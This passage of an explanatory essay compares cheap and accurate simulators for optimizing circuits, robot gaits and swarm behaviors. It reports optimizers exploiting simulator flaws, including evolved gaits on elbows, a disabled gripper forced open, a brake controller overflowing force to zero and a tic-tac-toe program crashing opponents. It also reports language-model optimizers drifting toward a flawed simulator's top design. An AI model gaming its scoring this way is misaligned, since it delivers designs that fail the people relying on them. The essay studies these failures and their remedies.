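Flynn usually divides this by the range of reference scores, so that 0 means the design chosen with the low-fidelity simulator was the best and 1 means it was the worst. Fidelity regret measures how much quality the engineer loses, not how far the simulated score exceeds the real one. A simulator that doubled every score would have zero fidelity regret, because the ranking would stay the same.

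Across 72 combinations of library, circuit and reference, the average regret was 0.369. Regret was at least 0.5 in 25 of them and zero in only six. Picking a logically correct circuit at random would give an average regret of about 0.541. For growth, the low-compute simulator's top design typically beat only 55% of the alternatives, barely better than chance.

Scaling can make a small loss look large. In one case with a regret of 0.870, the chosen circuit took only about 1.2 times as long to respond as the fastest one.

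### More search with the same simulator

Flynn then tested whether more search makes the loss worse. Language models proposed circuits, and Flynn used scores from the low-compute simulator to choose which ones to keep. Flynn graded the same selected circuits against two references at five increasing amounts of search. All the circuits came from one yeast library and computed AND with three gates.

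| Amount of search | Regret for growth | Regret for signal separation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 0.558 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.291 |
| 3 | 0.623 | 0.248 |
| 4 | 0.628 | 0.233 |
| 5 (most) | 0.674 | 0.199 |

More search made the circuits worse for growth and better for signal separation. The low-compute simulator's top design has a regret of 0.771 for growth and zero for signal separation, so in both cases the search was moving toward that design. The effect of more search therefore depends on how good the simulator's top design really is.

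Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger optimizer, found the less accurate simulator's top design in 86% of runs, compared with 60% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and its circuits had slightly higher regret. Regret rose with more search when the models received that simulator's scores as feedback, but not when they only proposed more circuits and kept the best.

However, the fast simulator does not predict growth. A circuit that has a strong signal but slows the cell down is closer to an objective exploit than to a simulator exploit, because the simulator's prediction of the signal may be correct. The references that add variation between cells measure something much closer to what the fast simulator scores, and their median regret was lower, about 0.2 compared with 0.47 for growth.

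### What two seconds of computing can buy

In the next experiment, Flynn gave every search the equivalent of two seconds of computing. That is enough for about 2,100 evaluations in the fast simulator. The growth model needs 2.2 times as much computing per evaluation, so it allows about 970. The model of variation between cells needs 67.4 times as much and allows only about 32.

The table gives the share of the regret that each search recovered. A score of 1 means the search found the best design, 0 means its design was as good as the low-compute simulator's top-ranked design, and a negative score means it was worse.

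| Simulator used in the search | Yeast, growth | Yeast, cell variation | *E. coli*, growth | *E. coli*, cell variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap only | 0.007 | −0.720 | −0.724 | 0.155 |
| Accurate only | 0.944 | −2.168 | 0.555 | 0.433 |
| Cheap with a learned correction | 0.770 | not affordable | −0.479 | not affordable |

The accurate model did much better for growth, where it needed little more computation. For cell variation in yeast, searching with only the accurate model did worse than searching with the less accurate one, because 32 evaluations were too few for either optimizer to leave its starting point. In the *E. coli* library, searching with 32 evaluations of the accurate model did better than searching with the less accurate one, so the right choice depended on the library as well as the computation required.

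The learned correction used 64 accurate evaluations to predict the error in the less accurate simulator's scores. For cell variation, those 64 evaluations alone took twice the budget. Such corrections explained 52% to 97% of the variation in the less accurate simulator's error on randomly chosen circuits, but a median of only 21% on the circuits that optimizers returned, where the corrections mattered most.

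Flynn also tried to make the fast simulator safer by running several copies with slightly different parameters and favoring designs that scored well in the worse cases. Of 608 selections made this way, 61 improved, 137 got worse and 410 stayed the same. The copies all left out the same physics, so their disagreement was little help in finding where the simulator was wrong.

### Re-scoring the best cheap designs

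An engineer can also use the fast simulator to shortlist designs and the accurate one to choose among them. In the earlier example, two-thirds of the budget covers 660,000 fast scores, and the rest covers accurate scores for the 340 designs that scored highest. If the two simulators' errors are independent, the chosen design has a real value of about 4.5, which its score overestimates by about 0.2. That real value is much better than the 3.44 from fast search alone or the 3.14 from accurate search alone, and close to the 4.8 of the best design among the 660,000.

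Re-scoring also protects against a rare artifact, as long as the accurate simulator doesn't share it. If one design in 10,000 has the artifact, about 66 affected designs reach the shortlist. The accurate simulator gives them low scores, and the other 274 shortlisted designs include one nearly as good as before.

Flynn tested this approach on 360 combinations of circuit, library, reference and budget, each time using 34% of the budget to re-score the faster simulator's top designs and then picking the best of them.

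| Method | Average regret above the best achievable |
|---|---|
| Cheap only | 0.305 |
| Accurate only | 0.034 |
| Re-scoring with 34% of the budget | 0.016 |

Re-scoring beat selection with the less accurate simulator alone in 330 of the 360 cases. It beat selection with the accurate simulator alone in 161 cases, tied in 37 and lost in 162, so its lower average comes from avoiding large losses rather than from winning more often.

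Flynn chose 34% using the same 360 cases and held out no library to test it. The search spaces were also tiny, with 15 to 4,845 designs each, so a shortlist could include a much larger share of the designs than in an ordinary search. The best fraction for a robot could be quite different.

The reference scores are also predictions, since they combine laboratory measurements of single gates and no one built the complete circuits to check them. Flynn's main count ignores the order of the gates, which can change how a circuit works. Including order gives 432,372 designs. When Flynn recalculated eight cases in full with order included, regret stayed above zero but changed by 0.273 on average, and the most extreme value fell from 0.999 to 0.123.

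Drug screening offers evidence from physical tests. *Shape-Based Virtual Screening of a Billion-Compound Library Identifies Mycobacterial Lipoamide Dehydrogenase Inhibitors* describes a search in which six of 88 tested molecules worked, but scores that took little computation did not distinguish them from the rest. A calculation of binding energy that took much more computation later ranked all six in its top 12. A random ranking would do that about once in 600,000 tries. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) reports that re-scoring with different methods also lowered the ranks of high-scoring non-binders for nine proteins. In both studies, the researchers already knew which molecules worked when they re-scored them.

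Cheap trials can also make accurate scores less noisy without affecting which design has the highest expected score. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a method called control variates for this. In its simplest form, an engineer estimates a policy's score as

A + c × (B − b)

A is the policy's average score in a few accurate trials, b is its average on the same trials in the fast simulator, and B is its average over many more fast trials. The constant c sets the size of the correction. An exploit that works in the fast simulator raises B and b equally on average, so it doesn't raise the estimate. If scores in the two simulators have a correlation of 0.9, 100 accurate trials can be as informative as about 500. But every policy still needs some accurate trials, so the method does more to reduce noise than to let the optimizer search more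 policies.

### Using cheap failures to find accurate ones

Some methods go further and continue the search in the accurate simulator from where a faster, less accurate one stopped. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) did this in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* to look for accidents involving a self-driving car. Their optimizer controlled a pedestrian at a crosswalk and the noise in the car's sensors, and earned more reward for causing collisions in more likely ways. Some collisions in the faster simulator were spurious, meaning they depended on its errors.

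The method first finds a collision in a fast simulator. It then starts the accurate simulator shortly before that collision and trains the optimizer to cause a collision from that point. Each time the optimizer succeeds, training moves to an earlier starting point. If it fails at five starting points in a row, the method discards the original collision as spurious. Ruling out a spurious collision usually takes little time because the first trials are short.

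| What the cheap simulator simplified | Accurate steps, direct search | Accurate steps, staged search | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 |
| No filtering of sensor noise | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 |
| A much simpler perception system | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

Staged search used fewer accurate steps in every case, but its fast steps also take time. In the case without noise filtering, it saved 26,200 accurate steps and used 112,000 fast ones, so it saved time only if an accurate step took more than 4.3 times as long as a fast one. Koren and colleagues give one result for each method, with no range over repeated runs.

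They also tried the method on DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator. After 265,450 steps in a faster simulator, the method found a collision in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took ten hours to run. At that speed, the 44,800 steps that a direct search took in the simpler test would have taken more than four days.

### Evolving through a chain of simulators

Buckingham and Bongard (2017), in *Physical Scaffolding Accelerates the Evolution of Robot Behavior*, used evolution to determine when to move from a simple simulator that needed less compute to a more accurate one. A robot had to move sideways to intercept two approaching objects. In the simple simulator, it moved at exactly the speed its controller set. The accurate one added wheels, momentum and friction. Each candidate carried a list that determined whether it would skip each trial, run it in the simple simulator or run it in the accurate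 one. Selection favored candidates with lower error and more trials in the accurate simulator.

They compared this with evolution in the accurate simulator alone, giving both methods 13 hours of processor time and repeating each run 30 times. The chain made no significant difference when the task had 10, 20 or 25 trials. With 30 trials, it produced lower error when evolution could also change either the friction alone or the friction, wheel size and motor strength together. It had no significant advantage at the end in the other six combinations.

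Two successes in 11 comparisons are modest evidence. The need to change the friction also limits what an engineer can conclude, because a designer who can choose a robot's wheels usually can't choose the floor. Buckingham and Bongard suggest that evolution has to find bodies that can move in the accurate simulator much as they did in the one that needs less compute. They did not build any of the robots.

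Flynn found that the order of the simulators matters. For growth in the yeast library, starting with the less accurate simulator and switching halfway through the budget recovered 78% of the regret, while the reverse order recovered 17%. Switching after a quarter of the budget recovered 89%, but using the accurate simulator throughout recovered 94%, so there was no reason to use the less accurate one when the accurate one needed only 2.2 times as much compute. For cell variation, where it needed 67 times as much, none of the mixed schedules did significantly better than using the less accurate simulator throughout.

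### When the cheap simulator misses the right design

The second simulator re-scores only the designs on the shortlist. In the example with 660,000 scores from the fast simulator, a design needs at least 4.64 to make the list. A design with a real value of 4.5 makes it somewhat less than half the time, which is good enough when several designs are nearly as good. But suppose the best designs depend on a real effect that the fast simulator leaves out, so it underrates all of them by 3 points. Each then has only about a 1 in 1,200 chance of making the list, however accurate the second simulator is.

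Artifacts can also crowd out the good designs. If one design in 1,000 has the 10-point artifact, about 660 designs have it, and they fill all 340 places. Re-scoring picks the best of those 340, which is worth about 3.0, slightly less than using the accurate simulator alone would give. Lyu and colleagues suggest choosing molecules from several ranges of rank instead of only from the top. In their model of large searches, this cut artifacts from 100% of the tested molecules to between 25% and 50%.

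Staged searches have the same weakness. Koren and colleagues warn that some accidents in an accurate simulator may have no close equivalent in a less accurate one, and that starting from an accident found in the less accurate simulator could make those harder to find. They consider this acceptable for finding a likely and instructive failure, but not for estimating how often a car will fail. In some of their tests, the second stage found no collision when it reused the neural network trained in the less accurate simulator, but found one when it started with a fresh network.

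Checking only the shortlist won't reveal the good designs it left out. Flynn tried to estimate regret by accurately scoring only the designs that the less accurate simulator ranked highest, and the estimates were too low throughout the range tested. Estimates from a random sample of designs approached the true regret as the sample grew. An engineer can therefore use some of the accurate simulator's runs to score designs outside the shortlist. If some of them beat the shortlist, the less accurate simulator is excluding good designs, though a small sample may contain none of the best ones.

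## What is lost when cheap simulators are given up

When engineers adopt a stricter test, such as a more accurate simulator or a second one, they reject candidates that a simpler simulator would have kept. It is a clear gain to reject the artifacts among them, which scored well only because of an error and would be useless on a real machine. But a strict test can also reject a behavior that works in reality, if the simulator predicts it badly. And it can reject a design that would fail as is but contains a usable idea, such as a gait too fast for real motors that might work at half the speed.

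An engineer can't tell from a low score which of these has been discarded without someone building the design, or at least studying how it moves.

### Learning where to trust the simulator

Mouret and colleagues tried to reject artifacts while keeping an ordinary, imperfect simulator. Their transferability approach predicts how closely a candidate's simulated behavior will match its real behavior, and optimizes both that predicted match and the simulated score as separate goals.

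They tried it on the four-legged robot whose gaits they had mapped. Evolution ran in the simulator with 40 gaits per generation for 200 generations. Every 20 generations, they ran the gait that differed most from the rest of the population on the robot and measured how far its real path departed from its simulated one. This took about ten robot trials in all.

The method estimates the mismatch of an untested gait from the tested ones that resemble it. It compares gaits by three simulated quantities: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading. If test i found a mismatch mᵢ, and its gait lies at a distance dᵢ from the new one, the estimate is

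Σ (mᵢ / dᵢᵖ) / Σ (1 / dᵢᵖ)

where p sets how quickly a test loses influence with distance. Suppose p is 2, and a gait lies at distance 1 from a test with a mismatch of 0.1 and at distance 3 from one with a mismatch of 0.9. Its estimated mismatch is 0.18. Evolution then looks for gaits that combine a long simulated distance with a small estimated mismatch. At the end, the engineer sets a limit on the mismatch and picks the gait within it that goes furthest in the simulator.

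Mouret and colleagues argue that mismatch is easier to learn than distance. A model that predicted the real distance from a few trials would have to learn the robot's mechanics almost from scratch. But a simple rule can often predict mismatch, for example that very fast leg movements never transfer, or that a robot whose body rises above a certain height is making an impossible jump.

They compared the transferability approach with four alternatives: evolving directly on the robot (20 trials), evolving only in simulation, adjusting the simulated winner in ten further steps on the robot, and learning a model of the real distance. The transferability approach produced the best real gaits, and these covered nearly the same distance in simulation as in reality, without any change to the simulator's physics.

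But the approach missed the best gaits, which covered about 1,500 millimeters on the robot, and this shortfall gives some measure of what is lost through caution. A gait that covers 1,500 millimeters in reality but only 600 in the simulator does badly on both goals, because its simulated distance is short and its simulated path is wrong. Caution may not explain the whole shortfall, though, since ten trials are few. The other methods did worse on average, so on this robot caution lost nothing compared with the practical alternatives. Mouret and colleagues knew what they had missed only because they had also mapped the real robot's gaits, which took about 15 hours of walking.

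*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) applies the same approach to a whole collection of walking gaits instead of a single winner.

### A robot with 13,000 gaits

An engineer can also keep a large variety of gaits and let the real robot choose among them. Cully, Clune and colleagues did this with a six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014). Their search algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides gaits into types and keeps the fastest gait it finds of each type. They defined the types by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, with five levels from 0% to 100% per foot, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 types. After 40 million simulated trials, the algorithm had found gaits for about 13,000 of them.

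The search took roughly two weeks on one computer. If each trial had needed ten times as much computation, the same two weeks would have allowed only 4 million trials, or about 256 per type instead of 2,560.

Cully and colleagues then damaged the real robot, for instance by removing a leg. The simulator had modelled only the intact robot on flat ground, so many of its predictions were now badly wrong. The robot corrected them as it tried gaits. After one trial, the estimate for any other gait is approximately

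its simulated speed + k × (measured speed − simulated speed of the gait just tried)

where k is close to 1 for very similar gaits and close to 0 for very different ones. With the settings in the paper, k is about 0.75 if the gaits differ by one level in one leg, and about 0.06 if one gait always keeps a certain foot on the ground and the other never does.

Suppose the simulator predicts 0.30 meters per second for a gait and the damaged robot reaches only 0.10. The estimate for a similar gait then falls from 0.28 to 0.13, while the estimate for a very different gait falls only from 0.25 to 0.24. The robot would try the very different gait next.

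The robot typically found a working gait in about eight trials, or about a minute. Depending on the damage, its new gaits had a median speed of 0.17 to 0.24 meters per second, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for a standard hand-designed gait. *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)* describes a less formal test. The university waxed the floor before a visit by well-known scientists, and the gait the team had prepared stopped working. The robot found another within a few minutes.

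A search for the single fastest gait would have thrown away nearly all of these alternatives. The experiment is therefore good evidence for running many trials and keeping varied results, which a fast simulator makes practical. It is not evidence that inaccurate physics helps, because a search in a more accurate simulator of the intact robot might have kept the same gaits, given enough computing time.

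If a gait does better than the simulator predicted, this method raises its estimates for similar gaits, whereas the transferability approach counts any mismatch against a gait. But the robot may still never try a gait that the simulator underrates, because it stops searching once a gait reaches 90% of the best remaining prediction. An artifact can also displace a legitimate gait of the same type before the robot tries anything.

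### Walking on elbows

One of the 15,625 types required the robot to keep all six feet off the ground the whole time. Lehman and colleagues, who include Cully, report that the team thought this impossible, but MAP-Elites found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The gait qualified because the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, before the robot's walk became steady.

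There seems to be no report of the real robot walking this way. Lehman and colleagues' picture shows the simulated robot, and the team describes its surprise in the press material without mentioning a physical trial. The real robot was also poorly equipped to measure this gait, because it measured its speed with a depth camera mounted on top of its body. Cully and colleagues report that the measurements could be wrong by several meters when the robot flipped over. They set implausible values to zero, so a real robot walking on its elbows might have scored zero however well it moved.

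No one appears to have tried the gait with a different contact model. Some version of it would probably still work, because an elbow that presses on a floor with any friction can push a body along. Its speed is much less certain, because it depends on how well the elbows grip. The search found the gait because Cully and colleagues had reserved a place for one they thought impossible, and they could have done the same in a more accurate simulator.

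### A gripper forced open

The other well-known surprise depends more on contact. Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, expecting the arm to do little more than push the box. According to Lehman and colleagues, the algorithm found a way to hit the box that forced the fingers open and left them holding it firmly, so the arm could carry it to many positions.

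Lehman and colleagues don't say whether a physical arm ever did this, or whether the trick worked under another contact model, where it could easily fail. Suppose the gripper strikes a 0.2-kilogram box and sets it moving at 1 meter per second. The average force is 100 newtons if the contact lasts 2 milliseconds, but only 10 if it lasts 20 milliseconds. Fingers that give way at 50 newtons would open in the first case and stay shut in the second. A simulator that locked the disabled joint completely would never show the trick.

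The forced grasp could therefore be an artifact or a real ability that a stricter simulator would miss. Even if it failed on a real arm, it might give an engineer the idea for a gripper with no motor, whose fingers spring apart when pushed against an object and then close on it.

In a similar case from 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to make a simulated arm reach for targets, and found that evolution took five times as long as before. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away and then whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. Once the motor worked again, nobody needed this controller. A real arm with a broken motor might use the same movement if friction in the joint held the robot still during the slow turn and let it slip during the fast one.

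### Exploits as debugging

The disabled motor also shows how a strange result can lead engineers to a fault. Lehman and colleagues argue that exploits can make debugging efficient because they expose faults that would otherwise stay in the simulator.

The most influential example of an exploit in a cheap simulator comes from Robert Feldt's work on aircraft brakes. The braking software sometimes applied a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero, just as adding 1 to 65,535 gives 0 in a format that can't hold a larger number. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot, so the software got a perfect score.

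This was worthless as a brake design, but it led Feldt to propose using evolution to test software for bugs and unusual behavior, and to help engineers refine their requirements. Lehman and colleagues report that others later recognized this work as an important early contribution to search-based software engineering, which applies optimizers to software engineering problems.

An exploit can also expose faults in other people's programs. In a 1997 class taught by Miikkulainen, students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed.

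Engineers can, however, look for bugs without letting those bugs determine which designs are chosen. They can check whether a frictionless spring keeps its energy, or shorten the time step and see whether a result changes. They can also reward a search directly for finding prediction errors, as Dann and colleagues did. Such a search can find errors that lower scores, such as RoboTwin's false contact, which waiting for exploits would miss.

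However, a separate search for bugs needs some way to recognize an error. Dann and colleagues needed data from the target system, and an energy test can't catch a wrong friction value. Feldt only needed to sense that the problem should have been harder. An optimizer also tries combinations that nobody would think to test.

Engineers can get this benefit without building any design that a faulty simulator recommends. They can run a fast search, inspect the winning designs, repair the simulator's faults and discard the designs. So the debugging argument supports using fast searches to improve simulators, but not to choose the final design.

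### Discovering swarm behaviors in simple simulators

Two recent studies of robot swarms offer better evidence that ideas from simple simulators can work on hardware. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors*, looked for everything eight small wheeled robots could do together. Each robot cost about $80 and could sense only whether another robot was in its line of sight. Four numbers controlled the whole swarm: a forward speed and a turning speed for when a robot saw another, and another pair for when it didn't.

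They did not score the swarm on any task. They used novelty search, which rewards a behavior for being unlike those already found. Its score is

novelty = average distance to the k most similar behaviors found so far

where a neural network, trained on videos of simulated swarms, supplies the distances. This kind of search has its own reason to find simulator errors, because a glitch can look like nothing seen before.

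Mattson and colleagues say that a high-fidelity simulator may be appropriate for optimizing one behavior. But their search had to test thousands of controllers over hundreds of time steps each, so they used a lightweight simulator and calibrated it against measurements of the robots. They exaggerated the difficulties they could not model well. For example, if real robots can't reliably slide past each other after a head-on collision, they suggest adjusting the friction so that the search doesn't find behaviors that exploit collisions.

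They also changed the robots to suit the simulator, because they improve whichever of the two is easier to change. Collisions often stopped the real robots from moving properly, so they fitted each robot with a bump shield. This reduces the reality gap without adding physics to the simulator, but engineers can do this only if they are free to redesign the robot.

The search found behaviors in which the robots gathered, followed each other in a circle or spread out, and all three worked on the real swarm without adjustment. Behaviors from an uncalibrated simulator were much less likely to work. A simple simulator was enough to discover these behaviors, but only after Mattson and colleagues had measured the robots.

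Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulate Less, Expect More*, explain the reasoning behind this kind of calibration. They deliberately make the simulated robots less capable than the real ones and the simulated world harsher. They hope that, for any set of conditions E,

chance of success in reality(E) ≥ chance of success in the simulator(E)

If that holds, a behavior that almost always works in the simulator should also work on real robots. With this method, three different groups of robots milled in a circle. Milling was already known, so the study shows that a crude simulator can guide real experiments, but not that it can be used to discover new behaviors.

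A harsher simulator is not automatically safer. One controller that Jakobi and colleagues evolved in a simulator with too much noise came to depend on that noise and hardly moved on the real robot.

Making a simulator deliberately pessimistic also rules out good behaviors. Real robots might be able to form a circle even if simulated robots with worse sensors can't. Vega and colleagues recognize this problem and advise first trying easy changes, such as reducing the added noise, when nothing works in the simulator.

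### Have accurate simulators rejected designs that work?

The strongest evidence for this kind of loss would be a behavior that an accurate simulator rejected but that later worked on a real machine. There appears to be no documented case of this. The simulator would have to be accurate in general but wrong about that behavior, since otherwise it would not have rejected it.

The policies that Truong and colleagues trained with full leg physics in iGibson did far better on the real robot than in simulation. An engineer who required a 50% success rate in simulation would have rejected a policy that worked most of the time on the real robot. But iGibson's physics, though detailed, was evidently not accurate for that robot.

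The quadruped is another partial case. So few gaits scored well in both its real and simulated maps that the simulator probably underrated some that worked well. But it was an ordinary rigid-body simulator, and a more accurate one might have rated them higher.

Engineers rarely build a design that has failed in simulation, so they would seldom discover that the simulator had wrongly rejected one. The few tests of rejected designs are too small to show how often this happens. None of the five kicks that failed in Eaton's second simulator was stable on the real robot, but with only five tests, the share of rejected kicks that would have worked could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Testing a random sample of rejected designs would give a better estimate, but an engineer would have to build about 60, and all of them would have to fail, to bring that limit below 5%.
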